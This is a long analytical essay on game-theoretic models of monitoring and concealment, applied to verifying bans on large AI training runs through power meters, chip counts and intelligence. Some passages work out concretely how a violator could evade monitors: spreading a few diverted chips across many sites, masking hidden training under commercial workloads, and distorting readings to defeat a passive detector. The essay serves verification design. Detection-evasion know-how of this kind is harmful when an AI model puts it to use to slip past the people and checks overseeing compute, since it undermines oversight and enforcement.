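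Commitment can be worth much more when operators with larger programmes are also better at hiding them. In an extreme example from Frankel and Kartik, the observer learns almost nothing without commitment and almost everything with it. For a power meter, the equivalent case is one where the largest violators are the best at hiding, which is plausible, since a state with the money for a large secret run can probably also pay to conceal it. The same correlation can produce several equilibria, so two monitors facing identical operators might settle on different weights, each correct given the hiding it leads to.

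### Evidence that arrives over time

A monitor can also wait for more readings before deciding. In *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options*, Cetemen and Margaria (2024) study an observer that watches a noisy stream of evidence and chooses when to take an irreversible action. Their leading example is a firm watching the price in a market it might enter. The incumbent knows whether demand is strong or weak, wants the other firm to stay out in either case, and can overproduce to push the price down. The entrant knows the incumbent's costs and motives and is unsure only about demand, whereas in Fischer and Verrecchia's problem the motive is private.

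If the incumbent is patient enough, it produces as much as it can whether demand is strong or weak. The entrant still learns about demand, because even at full output the price is higher when demand is strong. If the entrant is patient too, it waits until it is almost certain and does nearly as well as if it had known demand from the start, though the wait can become very long. If only the entrant is patient, the incumbent gives up distorting the price, because persuading the entrant would take too long to be worth the cost.

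Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their observer is an investor who wants to stop funding a startup if it is not viable. A viable startup produces good performance figures on average, and a non-viable one can pay to match them exactly. As both sides become very patient, the non-viable startup imitates a viable one so closely that the investor learns nothing useful from the figures and gains nothing by waiting. The imitation is never complete, because the investor would then ignore the figures and the startup would be wasting money.

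The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much the informed side can distort what the observer sees. Suppose a compliant site draws 70 megawatts on average and a violating site would draw 80. If the violator can hide at most 6 megawatts, its average reading is still 74, and a monitor that keeps measuring will eventually detect the 4-megawatt gap. If daily readings vary independently by about 10 megawatts, nine days of averaging is enough to detect a gap of 10 megawatts, while a gap of 4 takes about eight weeks. If the violator can hide all 10 megawatts, it can eliminate the gap. Before relying on long observation, a monitor therefore needs to know whether a violator can fully reproduce a compliant reading, and what it would have to give up to do so.

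Better instruments have different effects in the two cases. In Cetemen and Margaria's model, less noise has the same effect as more patience on both sides, so a nearly perfect meter would leave the observer nearly fully informed. In Ekmekci and colleagues' model, an investor who can act quickly may be worse off with a clearer signal. A non-viable startup that did not imitate a viable one would be detected almost at once, so it imitates intensively, and in the limit the investor does no better than with no signal. This investor does best with some noise. A delay in acting is sometimes best too, because a startup that does not expect to lose its funding soon has less reason to manipulate the signal.

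The timing of the startup's manipulation also gives a prediction that a monitor could check. In the numerical example of Ekmekci and colleagues, the non-viable startup does not manipulate its figures while the investor puts the chance that it is non-viable below about 20%. It manipulates most at about 57%, when the investor starts to withdraw, and gives up above 63%. Average performance therefore improves as the investor gets closer to withdrawing. They suggest that this may explain why companies such as Theranos and Luckin Coffee reported impressive results shortly before investors pulled their money. For monitoring, this implies that a run of innocent-looking readings should be less reassuring from a site already under strong suspicion than from an unsuspected one.

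Neither model gives the informed side a private skill at hiding. If an operator with a fixed k hides the same amount every day, averaging a year of readings removes the meter's random error but not the operator's distortion.

### What further readings restore

The exact figures in the table assume, for convenience, that the monitor's estimate is a linear function of one reading and that x and k follow normal distributions. A normal distribution for k gives a few operators a negative ability to hide, which is meaningless. Ball avoids that problem with bounded distributions that keep the best estimate linear. A harder problem is that most declared sites may be doing no prohibited training. The true distribution of x would then have a large spike at zero, the best estimate would no longer be linear, and the percentages would change. The loss of information does not depend on linearity, however.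 Ball proves that when abilities vary independently enough across operators, no equilibrium of the signalling game, linear or otherwise, reveals everything the observer could have learned from undistorted readings.

The assumption of a single reading matters most in practice, because the monitor can add another. Suppose it adds a second instrument that also measures x, such as a log of chip activity, and that skill at falsifying logs is unrelated to skill at bypassing meters. With a stake of 1, the remaining uncertainty drops from 32% to about 9%. It would drop only to 19% if the operator hid as much from each instrument as it had from the meter alone. But the operator hides less, because the monitor now relies less on each reading and there is less to gain from distorting it. With a stake of 3, a second instrument cuts the remaining uncertainty from 60% to 33%, which is close to the level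 for one instrument with a stake of 1.

Some of this gain survives even if the same operators are good at evading both instruments. If distorting each one takes separate effort, the remaining uncertainty with a stake of 1 is about 15%. But if one action distorts both, the second instrument adds nothing. A monitor that could add only one more instrument might do best to choose one that every operator would find equally hard to distort.

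Ball also considers an intermediary that collects the separate readings and passes on only a combined score, which generally leads to more accurate decisions than full disclosure. The best score underweights some readings to discourage distortion and overweights others so that it remains right on average. The receiver would like to reweight the readings but cannot see them individually. An international inspectorate could act as the intermediary by reporting an overall finding to governments and keeping the raw data to itself. Governments would have to accept a finding they could not recompute, which may be hard to negotiate between rivals.

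## Theory of a suspect who may be able to disrupt intelligence

*Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024) studies a state that must decide whether to punish a suspect who may have scrambled the intelligence about what it did. The main example is a secret programme to build a nuclear bomb, which a stronger state could attack. For AI, the punishment might be to disable a rival's project, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects states to do. In the model, a suspect either can scramble the evidence or cannot, and only the suspect knows which.

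### The game

The suspect moves first and secretly complies or violates. The other state, the punisher, then receives an intelligence report, which is either an alarm or an all-clear. Both sides know how accurate these reports are. In the example below, the accuracy is 90%, so a violator normally sets off an alarm 90% of the time and an innocent suspect 10% of the time. The punisher then punishes or holds back, and the game ends.

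A suspect that can disrupt intelligence can secretly make the report random, so that it gives an alarm half the time whatever the suspect has done. Both sides know the probability the punisher assigns to the suspect having this ability.

The payoffs in the example are invented. The model requires only that each side ranks the four outcomes in this order.

| | Punisher holds back | Punisher punishes |
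|---|---|---|
| Suspect complies | Suspect 0.6, punisher 1 | Suspect 0.3, punisher 0.4 |
| Suspect violates | Suspect 1, punisher 0 | Suspect 0, punisher 0.7 |

The punisher gets 0.7 for punishing a violator, because the punishment also destroys whatever the violator built, and 0 for letting the violator go. If it punishes an innocent suspect, it does 0.6 worse than if it had held back. It therefore prefers to punish when the chance of a violation is above 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%, and is indifferent at that threshold.

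Only violators disrupt intelligence, because disruption cuts a violator's chance of setting off an alarm from 90% to 50% but would raise an innocent suspect's from 10% to 50%. Alarms remain informative, since a violator who disrupts still sets them off five times as often as an innocent suspect.

Ma and colleagues prove that each combination of accuracy and suspicion has essentially one equilibrium, and that the combinations fall into five regions. In the two regions where intelligence is accurate, the punisher never punishes after an all-clear and punishes after only some alarms, because accurate intelligence deters most violations and many of the remaining alarms are false. If disruption is unlikely, suspects who can disrupt intelligence always violate, and those who cannot sometimes do. If disruption is likely, the punisher punishes after more alarms, suspects who can disrupt violate only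 sometimes, and those who cannot never do.

In two more regions, intelligence is inaccurate, and the punisher punishes after every alarm and some all-clears. Suspects follow the same pattern as when intelligence is accurate. In the fifth region, accuracy and suspicion are both moderate. The punisher follows the report, all capable suspects violate, and no others do. With the example's payoffs and an accuracy of 60%, this happens when the probability that the suspect can disrupt intelligence is between about 41% and 51%.

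If a suspect would lose more by being caught in a violation than it would gain by getting away with one, the harsher regions and the middle one disappear, and the punisher never punishes after an all-clear.

### More suspicion and more violations

At 90% accuracy, only the two lenient regions matter. With the example's payoffs, the boundary between them is a 14.6% probability that the suspect can disrupt intelligence.

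Suppose first that nobody can disrupt. Let p be the probability that the suspect violates and q the share of alarms that the punisher acts on. Violations produce alarms with probability 0.9p, and innocent behaviour produces them with probability 0.1(1 − p). The punisher is indifferent when 46% of alarms are genuine, which requires p = 8.7%. The suspect gets 0.6 − 0.03q from complying and 1 − 0.9q from violating, and these are equal when q = 46%. (The two figures of 46% match by coincidence.)

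Suppose there is a 5% chance that the suspect can disrupt intelligence. A capable suspect gets 1 − 0.5q, or 0.77, from violating and 0.59 from complying, so it always violates. Its violations add genuine alarms. If incapable suspects kept violating at the old rate, the punisher would act on every alarm, and incapable suspects would then do better by complying. Their violation rate therefore falls to 6.0%, which brings the share of genuine alarms back to 46%.

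When 30% of suspects are capable, they cannot all violate in equilibrium. If they did, 68% of alarms would be genuine even if no incapable suspect violated. The punisher would then act on every alarm, and a capable suspect would get a higher payoff from complying (0.57) than from violating (0.5). In equilibrium, the punisher acts on 85% of alarms, which leaves capable suspects indifferent and deters all incapable ones.

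| Probability that the suspect can disrupt | 0 | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate if it cannot disrupt | 8.7% | 6.0% | 0 |
| Violation rate if it can disrupt | – | 100% | 49% |
| Overall violation rate | 8.7% | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Share of alarms the punisher acts on | 46% | 46% | 85% |
| Chance of a violation after an all-clear | 1.0% | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| Payoff to a suspect who cannot disrupt | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.574 |
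| Payoff to a suspect who can disrupt | – | 0.770 | 0.574 |
| Payoff to the punisher | 0.913 | 0.893 | 0.854 |

Ma and colleagues describe suspects as less aggressive when suspicion of disruption is higher. This is true of each type in the table, but the overall violation rate still rises from 8.7% to 14.6% because the mix of suspects changes. When 5% of suspects can disrupt intelligence, the incapable suspects' violation rate has fallen by nearly a third, but the capable ones violate every time. Once more than 14.6% of suspects are capable, the overall rate stops rising because capable suspects violate less often as they become more common.

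The overall violation rate has to rise because the punisher still won't act unless at least 46% of alarms are genuine. A violator that disrupts intelligence sets off an alarm only half the time, so reaching that share takes more violations.

### Punishing the innocent

In the example, an innocent suspect's chance of being punished rises from 4.6% to 8.5% as the probability that a suspect can disrupt intelligence rises from zero to 30%. Among 1,000 suspects, the punisher hits 73 innocent ones instead of 42. The increase happens all at once at the 14.6% boundary, where the punisher starts to act on most alarms. The risk also rises for innocent suspects who could not disrupt anything.

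The punisher in this model already reasons perfectly, yet 54% of its punishments fall on innocent suspects in all three cases, so more accurate suspicion would not help much. Real governments can do worse. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion describes how analysts had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from them. Some later took evidence against a weapons programme as a sign that Iraq was still hiding one. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes with the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts called this a "cover story" for uranium enrichment. After the invasion, investigators found that rockets were the best explanation.

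Suspected disruption justifies part of that reasoning. In the example, the chance of a violation after an all-clear is 1.0% if no suspect can disrupt intelligence, and 8.7% if 30% of suspects can. But 8.7% is lower than the punisher's estimate before the report, which was 14.6%. Even if every suspect could disrupt intelligence, an all-clear would not be evidence of guilt, because an innocent suspect would produce one 90% of the time and a disrupting violator only 50% of the time.

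Iraq also fits the model poorly because Saddam Hussein did not have the weapons. Ma and colleagues cite him as someone who disrupted American intelligence, but in their model an innocent suspect never disrupts it. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, suggest that he may have wanted Iran and his own army to believe he was armed. If innocent states also obscure the evidence, for such reasons or to protect commercial secrets, an alarm is a less reliable sign of guilt than it is in the example.

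### Why a suspect cannot renounce the ability

When there is a 30% chance that the suspect can disrupt intelligence, both sides would be better off if that chance were known to be zero. The punisher's payoff would rise from 0.854 to 0.913 and the suspect's from 0.574 to 0.586, even for a suspect who currently has the ability.

A suspect cannot get this gain by promising not to disrupt intelligence. If the punisher believed the promise, it would go back to acting on only 46% of alarms. A suspect that had secretly kept the ability could then violate, disrupt the report and get 0.770. Since every capable suspect would be tempted to make the promise and break it, the punisher has no reason to believe it.

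Disruption benefits the suspect only if the other side thinks it unlikely, according to the abstract that Ma and colleagues published with a 2020 draft. Their claim that a capable suspect and the punisher would both gain from a convincing renunciation is too general, because at 5% a capable suspect gets 0.770 and would drop to 0.586 by giving the ability up. A state that nobody suspects of tampering would therefore resist tamper-proof instruments, while one under heavy suspicion might welcome them. In the example, the heavily suspected state would gain only 0.012, so it would not accept much intrusion in return.

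The results also depend on how crude the disruption is. To go beyond the published model, suppose disruption made a violator's reports look exactly like an innocent suspect's, with alarms 10% of the time. If there were a 30% probability that a suspect had this ability, every capable suspect would violate, because acting on alarms would almost never catch one. Overall violations would rise to 33%, more than twice the rate with a coin toss, and the punisher's payoff would fall to 0.67. Commercial cover for a banned training run could have nearly the same effect if the site's readings looked like those of an ordinary business.

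### Better intelligence and the option to open up

Jelnov and colleagues analyse a similar conflict in which nobody can disrupt intelligence, but an innocent suspect can open its facilities to prove that it has no weapon. Opening them harms some suspects much more than others, and the punisher does not know how much it would harm the suspect it faces. The harm may be a loss of face, or a loss of security if the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman are right that monitoring can reveal enough to endanger a state.

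Jelnov and colleagues find that more accurate intelligence never hurts either side on average and makes an attack less likely. They suggest that a suspect might even benefit from leaking information to its enemy. The example above shows the same pattern when nobody can disrupt the intelligence. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, violations fall from 36% to 8.7%, and the share of alarms that the punisher acts on falls from 83% to 46%. The punisher's payoff rises from 0.636 to 0.913, and the suspect's rises from 0.5 to 0.586.

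When intelligence is poor, however, a small improvement can increase violations. If the punisher punishes after every alarm and some all-clears, the improvement makes it trust all-clears more, so suspects violate more often. With several suspects, better evidence about who was responsible can also weaken deterrence, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*.

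Poor intelligence can also lead to an attack on a suspect it has correctly cleared. Jelnov and colleagues give an example in which intelligence is 80% accurate. Suspects that would lose little from inspection allow it, and the rest refuse. Of those that refuse, 82% build a bomb. Even after an all-clear, the chance that a refusing suspect has a bomb is 53%, and the punisher attacks after 37.5% of all-clears. Counting attacks after false alarms, the punisher attacks half of the innocent suspects that refuse inspection.

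The problem arises partly because the punisher must decide whether to attack without first finding out the truth. Jelnov and colleagues contrast this with inspection games, where an inspector can audit a suspect and learn for certain whether it complied before taking tough measures. If a monitor of AI training could investigate an alarm before imposing a penalty, it would avoid many of the wrongful punishments in these examples.

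*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a suspect that can allow inspection and also has a technology for disrupting the punisher's intelligence. Both sides know that the suspect has this technology and how often it works, but only the punisher knows how accurate its own intelligence is. In one example, raising the technology's success rate from zero to one half lowers the payoff of a suspect that refuses inspection from 0.25 to 0.206, and raises the highest inspection cost that a suspect will accept from 0.05 to 0.094. A known ability to disrupt can therefore lead more states to let inspectors in, although those that still refuse violate more often, 77% of the time instead of 67%. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, more accurate intelligence makes suspects less open to inspection, because an innocent suspect with less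 reason to fear a mistaken attack has less reason to accept one.

### Chosen abilities and secret beliefs

So far the accuracy of intelligence and the chance of disruption have been fixed. Ma and colleagues sketch an earlier stage in which the punisher invests in accuracy and the suspect invests in a disruption technology of a chosen quality. They don't solve this game for particular costs, but their formulas give the most that intelligence could be worth. Without intelligence, the punisher in the main example would get a payoff of 0.538. A 90% accurate system would therefore be worth at most 0.375 to the punisher if nobody could disrupt it, and at most 0.315 if there were a 30% chance that the suspect could.

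They also report that suspicion of disruption lowers the value of additional accuracy or leaves it unchanged, but this holds only within each region and can fail across regions. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% adds 0.044 to the punisher's payoff if no suspect can disrupt intelligence and 0.067 if there is a 30% probability that the suspect can. In the second case, the extra accuracy cuts the violation rate from 14.6% to 7.9%, even though it doesn't affect disrupted reports. It reduces false alarms from innocent suspects, so the punisher is willing to act on an alarm at a lower violation rate.

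Another assumption is that the suspect knows how strongly the punisher suspects disruption. Governments usually keep such judgements secret, and secrecy can reverse the finding that more suspicion leaves the punisher worse off. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the punisher puts the chance that the suspect can disrupt intelligence at either 10% or 90%, and the suspect does not know which. The very suspicious punisher always punishes and expects a payoff of 0.735. The less suspicious punisher punishes regardless of the report 21% of the time, follows the report otherwise, and expects a payoff of 0.611.

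The suspicious punisher does better because the suspect does not see the punisher's belief and so cannot adjust to it. Capable suspects violate every time, so a punisher that is nearly sure it faces one expects nearly all of its punishments to be correct. If it is wrong about the suspect's abilities, it will punish many innocent suspects without noticing a problem, since it ignores its intelligence. Ignoring the intelligence loses little in this example because it is only 55% accurate.

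The results also change when only the punisher knows how good its intelligence is. Ma and Biran (2023), in *Attacking a nuclear facility*, find that better intelligence then no longer necessarily helps the suspect. Both sides behave less aggressively when the suspect believes the intelligence is good. A monitor with accurate instruments would therefore have a reason to disclose their accuracy to operators, if it could do so without revealing how to evade the instruments.

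## Theory of hiding prohibited training in commercial computing

A violator that runs a commercial data centre may not need to disrupt monitoring, because its lawful work already makes the readings hard to interpret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a limit on how much undeclared computing an operator can hide this way from a perfect power meter.

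An operator can hide prohibited training by doing the work it declares and secretly running more on the same machine. The monitor sees only the total energy used, which does not determine the number of operations, because the energy per operation depends on things a meter cannot detect, such as the number format (how many bits represent each number) and the values the chip multiplies. The monitor has to allow for an honest operator who uses a lot of energy on the declared work, so a dishonest operator can do that work with as little energy as possible and use the difference for hidden work.

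Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that declared work uses. The hidden work, also as a share of capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = A·h + B, and capacity limit = R·(1 − h).

A is the spread in the energy used by a declared operation, divided by the lowest energy used by a hidden one. B is the slack in idle power and other overheads. R is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared work's. For an Nvidia A100 chip, the measurements imply limits of roughly 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

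When declared work fills 10% of the chip, energy is the tighter limit, and hidden work can reach 0.47 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The worst case for the monitor is at 42%, where the energy and capacity limits both allow 1.16. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast as declared 16-bit ones.) At 90%, the capacity limit allows only 0.2, and a full chip has no room for hidden work. More declared work therefore provides more cover up to 42%, but beyond that point the shrinking spare capacity limits hidden work. An agreement could make hiding harder by sealing idle chips, so that declared work nearly fills those still switched on.

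The bound of 1.16 assumes that the operator gets the most favourable value of every hidden quantity at once, which may be impossible. In an attack on real hardware, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41. The bound drops to 0.34 if the monitor can re-run the declared work and also knows the chip's clock speed, and to 0.059 if it can make further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power. If the monitor re-runs the work without knowing the clock speed, which no monitor can yet observe reliably, the bound stays near 1.

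Monitoring for longer does not reduce this bound, because the meter is already perfect and the energy used per operation is as uncertain over a month as over a day. The bound applies to a single chip, and extending it to a whole facility is an open problem. Standard statistics with invented numbers can illustrate what happens at larger scales.

### How hiding room grows with the industry

Suppose an industry has one million chips, and the monitor predicts how many lawful work will use. Its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, or 20,000 chips. To keep false alarms at 5%, the monitor sounds an alarm only when use exceeds the prediction by 1.645 standard deviations, or about 33,000 chips. For the monitor to miss a diversion only 5% of the time, the diversion must raise the average reading by another 1.645 standard deviations. The smallest diversion it can reliably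 detect is therefore 3.29 × 20,000, or about 66,000 chips.

That minimum measures how much computing a violator could hide, although smaller diversions also risk detection. The monitor would catch a diversion of 33,000 chips half the time. Still, 66,000 H100 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under eleven hours.

Suppose the same chips are spread across 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. The monitor predicts each site's use to within 2%, or 200 chips, and its errors at different sites are independent. Some sites use more than predicted and others less, so the errors partly cancel when the monitor adds them up. The standard deviation of the total is 200 × √100 = 2,000 chips, and the smallest reliably detectable diversion falls to about 6,600 chips.

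The violator would have to spread those 6,600 chips across all 100 sites, about 66 at each, because a monitor that also checked each site separately would notice if they were all in one place. Such a monitor could reliably detect about 1,000 diverted chips at a single site, even with its threshold tightened so that the 100 checks together produce a false alarm only 5% of the time.

Whether hiding room keeps pace with the industry depends on how the industry grows and on whether the monitor's errors are independent.

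| Monitor's errors and form of growth | Detectable diversion, 1 million chips | Detectable diversion, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage error everywhere | 66,000 | 660,000 |
| Independent errors, 100 sites that grow larger | 6,600 | 66,000 |
| Independent errors, more sites of 10,000 chips | 6,600 | 21,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between sites, more sites of 10,000 chips | 22,000 | 209,000 |

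The third row is the only one where the room to hide prohibited training grows much more slowly than the industry, in proportion to the square root of the industry's size. A correlation of 0.1 between errors at different sites removes most of the monitor's advantage, because adding more sites does not cancel the shared part of the error.

Shared errors seem likely. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so if the monitor misjudged how one company serves its customers, the same error would recur at many sites. The operator can also create shared errors by quietly running lawful work more efficiently at every site, which would make all the monitor's predictions too high. The figure of 6,600 therefore applies only to errors that the operator cannot influence.

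The 2% error is an assumption, and the room for hiding prohibited training grows in proportion to it. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use among the open problems in verification. If the error were 10%, the two figures for one million chips would rise to 329,000 and 33,000.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's AI computing at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. If all sites shared a 2% error, the hiding room in an industry of that size would be about 990,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with one million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If the errors were independent and every site had 10,000 chips, the hiding room would be about 25,000 H100 equivalents.

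Epoch AI estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate it would be near 45 million chips by December 2026. The amount of computing that could be hidden would have tripled if the monitor's errors were shared across sites, and risen by about 70% if they were independent. Actual sites are much larger than the 10,000 chips assumed here. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026. If those sites were equal in size and the monitor's errors were independent, it could reliably detect a diversion as small as 0.7% of their combined capacity, compared with 6.6% if the errors were shared.

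Some readings become more useful as the number of chips grows. Chips training a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results in step, about once a second, so their power swings add up in proportion to their number. The combined fluctuations of chips doing unrelated work grow only with the square root of their number. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for this rhythm in simulated data and detect training even when it makes up only 20% of the load. The size effect is therefore strongest for a monitor that measures totals and ignores patterns.

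### Smaller shares and longer runs

A violator can also divert fewer chips and train for longer. Let s be the share of a site's K chips that it diverts, and σ the standard deviation of the monitor's daily error. The diversion raises each day's reading by sK/σ standard deviations. When daily errors are independent, the evidence from each day adds up, and the right measure of it is the square:

evidence per day = (sK/σ)².

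A run that needs W chip-days takes W/(sK) days, so

total evidence = (sK/σ)² × W/(sK) = W·s·K/σ².

As the violator's share s shrinks, evidence per day falls in proportion to s², but progress falls only in proportion to s. Halving the share therefore doubles the length of the run and halves the total evidence it leaves.

For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs roughly 30,000 chip-days. The site has 10,000 chips and the daily error is 200. To catch the run 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor needs total evidence of 3.29², or 10.8.

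| Chips diverted | Share of site | Days needed | Evidence per day | Total evidence | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 75 | 4 | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 2% | 150 | 1 | 150 | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 750 | 0.04 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| 14 | 0.14% | 2,143 | 0.0049 | 10.5 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 7,500 | 0.0004 | 3 | 53% |

At a single site, dilution alone works badly for the violator, which would have to train on four chips for more than 20 years to get close to even odds of escaping detection.

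Training for that long would also be pointless. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware value, training methods and spending. If a run lasts longer than that, one started later on better hardware would overtake it. Under restrictions like those in MIRI's draft, the assumed growth rates of 6%, 50% and 3% give a limit of about 740 days. In the example, the violator would then need at least 40 chips, and the monitor would almost certainly catch it.

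This depends on the daily errors being independent. If the monitor has misjudged how efficiently the site serves its customers, the same error will recur every day, and the monitor will learn little more from a year of readings than from a single day's. The violator could then divert 329 chips, finish training in three months and still have a 50% chance of escaping detection. The ambiguity about energy costs in Kimpson and colleagues' model persists in this way.

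*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) solves a game in which two countries agree to pause AI development and either can secretly resume. The other country discovers a secret advance at a rate of m findings a month, and a finding helps only if it arrives within w months, while there is still time to respond. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−mw). The game has no commercial cover, so m does not depend on how thinly the violator spreads its work. If cover made m proportional to s² and w proportional to 1/s, mw would be proportional to s. In the paper's main example, the chance of a timely finding is 32% when monitoring is just enough to deter. Under these proportions, halving the share s would cut that chance to 17%.

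### More sites instead of more time

Spreading a run over more sites has the same effect as waiting, but the violator gets its model sooner. If it diverts 40 chips at each of four sites, the run takes about six months instead of two years. Each site produces a quarter as much evidence, so the total is still 30. Adding sites shortens the run without changing the total evidence, which depends on how many chips the violator diverts at each site. With four chips at each of 100 sites, a run that would have taken 20 years at one site takes 75 days, and the monitor still has only a 53% chance of catching it.

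The monitor can respond by metering smaller groups of chips. Suppose it divides every site into 100 metered units of 100 chips and predicts each unit's reading to within 2%, again with independent errors. The error for a whole site falls from 200 chips to 20, and the evidence from a given diversion rises a hundredfold. Diverting four chips per site would no longer be safe for the violator. If all the units at a site shared the same error, the extra meters would not help.

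Splitting up a run also makes training harder. In the method Parshall considers, each group of chips (an island) holds a full copy of the model, trains it separately for a while, and then exchanges updates with the other islands. The memory of one island therefore limits the size of the model. A violator restricted to small islands has to train a smaller model for longer to reach the same performance, which takes more computing. Four H100 chips, a quarter of the number MIRI's draft would allow in an unregistered cluster, have about 320 gigabytes of memory in total.

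How much this protects the monitor is less clear. In Parshall's simulations, the overhead is trivial unless there are many islands with little memory and slow connections. The thinnest slices meet that description, but a violator with a few hundred chips at each site would lose little by spreading out. Scher and Thiergart suggest deliberately making coordination harder. An agreement could cap the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips at a level high enough to send text to customers but too low to exchange training updates.

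Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find the hidden work. If one site in 100 is involved, inspectors who choose at random have to visit 95 to be 95% sure of finding it. If four are involved, they need 52 visits, and if 29 are involved, they need only nine. If an operator used all 100, inspectors would find the hidden work on the first visit where they were able to recognise it.

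Few businesses are large enough to hide a training run concentrated at one site. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP completed within two years would need about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts. A violator in the United States would have only about fifty industrial sites to choose from if it wanted to hide the run outside the declared data centres, at a business using at least five times as much power.

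### Cover that pays for itself

Commercial computing used as cover can earn a profit, unlike the incumbent's price cuts in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. In the shared-error example, the violator has a 50% chance of hiding 33,000 chips among a million, or one for every 30 lawful chips. If each hidden chip were worth $90 a day to the violator, it would keep adding lawful chips even if each of those lost $3 a day. Usually it would not have to accept any loss.

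Using chips for hidden training means losing the money they could have earned from customers. That loss may be close to nothing at night or in a half-empty data centre. Tests on hardware show that disguising the training itself can cost more.

An operator's lawful business is also harder to interpret than a price cut. An honest company would expand a profitable business too, so the monitor can infer little about intent from the size of the business.

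An operator with more lawful computing to mask prohibited training also tampers less with the monitor's readings. In the earlier power-meter example, the monitor's uncertainty about prohibited training had a variance of 4, and the operator hid w megawatts, where w was the weight the monitor put on the reading. Suppose lawful work draws 70 megawatts, the monitor can predict it to within 2%, and there is no other noise. The weight is then 0.67, so the operator hides 0.67 megawatts, and the monitor's remaining variance is 1.3. If the lawful work doubles to 140 megawatts, the weight falls to 0.34, so the operator hides about half as much, but the remaining variance doubles to 2.6. The variance rises because the monitor can correct for the tampering but not for errors in its forecast of customer demand.

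When hiding ability is private information, as in the models of Fischer and Verrecchia and of Frankel and Kartik, its variance matters more than its average. In the earlier example, with a stake of 1, 32% of the monitor's initial uncertainty remained. Quadrupling the variance of hiding ability raises that to 50%, whatever the average ability is.

Outsiders know little about how much commercial computing each operator has in which to hide prohibited training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have not been matched to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of these are in the category attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, commercial secrecy may hide what the chips are used for.

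Commercial cover also weakens the remedy of committing in advance to trust the meter less, because that commitment discourages tampering but does not make customer demand more predictable. Adding forecast error with a variance of 1 to the example raises the remaining uncertainty from 32% to 55% and reduces the gain from committing to a lower weight from about 3 percentage points to 0.3.

Commercial cover most changes the model of disruption by Ma and colleagues, in which only violators scramble the evidence. Innocent states may also have a lot of commercial cover. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing is not used by the top laboratories. Suppose cover reduces the accuracy of intelligence from 90% to 70% for every suspect, guilty or innocent, and nobody can disrupt the intelligence further. With the earlier payoffs, the violation rate rises from 8.7% to 27%. An innocent suspect's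 chance of being punished rises from 4.6% to 20%, compared with 8.5% when 30% of suspects could disrupt intelligence.

An innocent state could clear itself by switching chips off under seal, but it would lose the income they would have earned. States with the most profitable industries would therefore lose the most.

### Detection rules for an opponent who adapts

The threshold in the size example comes from the standard approach to detection, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The monitor sets the false-alarm rate it will accept, then chooses the rule that catches the most violations at that rate. That rule raises an alarm when a reading is sufficiently more likely under a violation than under compliance. The approach assumes that the monitor knows how likely each reading is in both cases, but an opponent who studies the rule can change those probabilities.

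Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, add such an opponent. An attacker intercepts messages on their way to the detector, knows whether their source is normal or abnormal, and can replace them. The attacker wants to avoid detection but faces a penalty that grows with the difference between the distorted messages and the originals. Hu, Chen and Zhu calculate this difference as relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

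A passive detector applies the ordinary rule and does not suspect interference. The attacker leaves normal messages alone and makes abnormal ones less likely to fall where they would set off an alarm. If the detector would catch a fraction P of undistorted violations, their cost function implies that it now catches

P·e^(−1/λ) / (P·e^(−1/λ) + 1 − P),

where λ is the price of a unit of distortion, and avoiding certain detection is worth 1. A rule designed to catch 95% of violations catches 87% when λ is 1, 72% when it is 0.5, and 11% when it is 0.2. The passive detector still believes that it catches 95%. Since commercial cover can make distortion cheap or even profitable, a monitor that calibrated its alarm on operators with no reason to hide could be badly overconfident.

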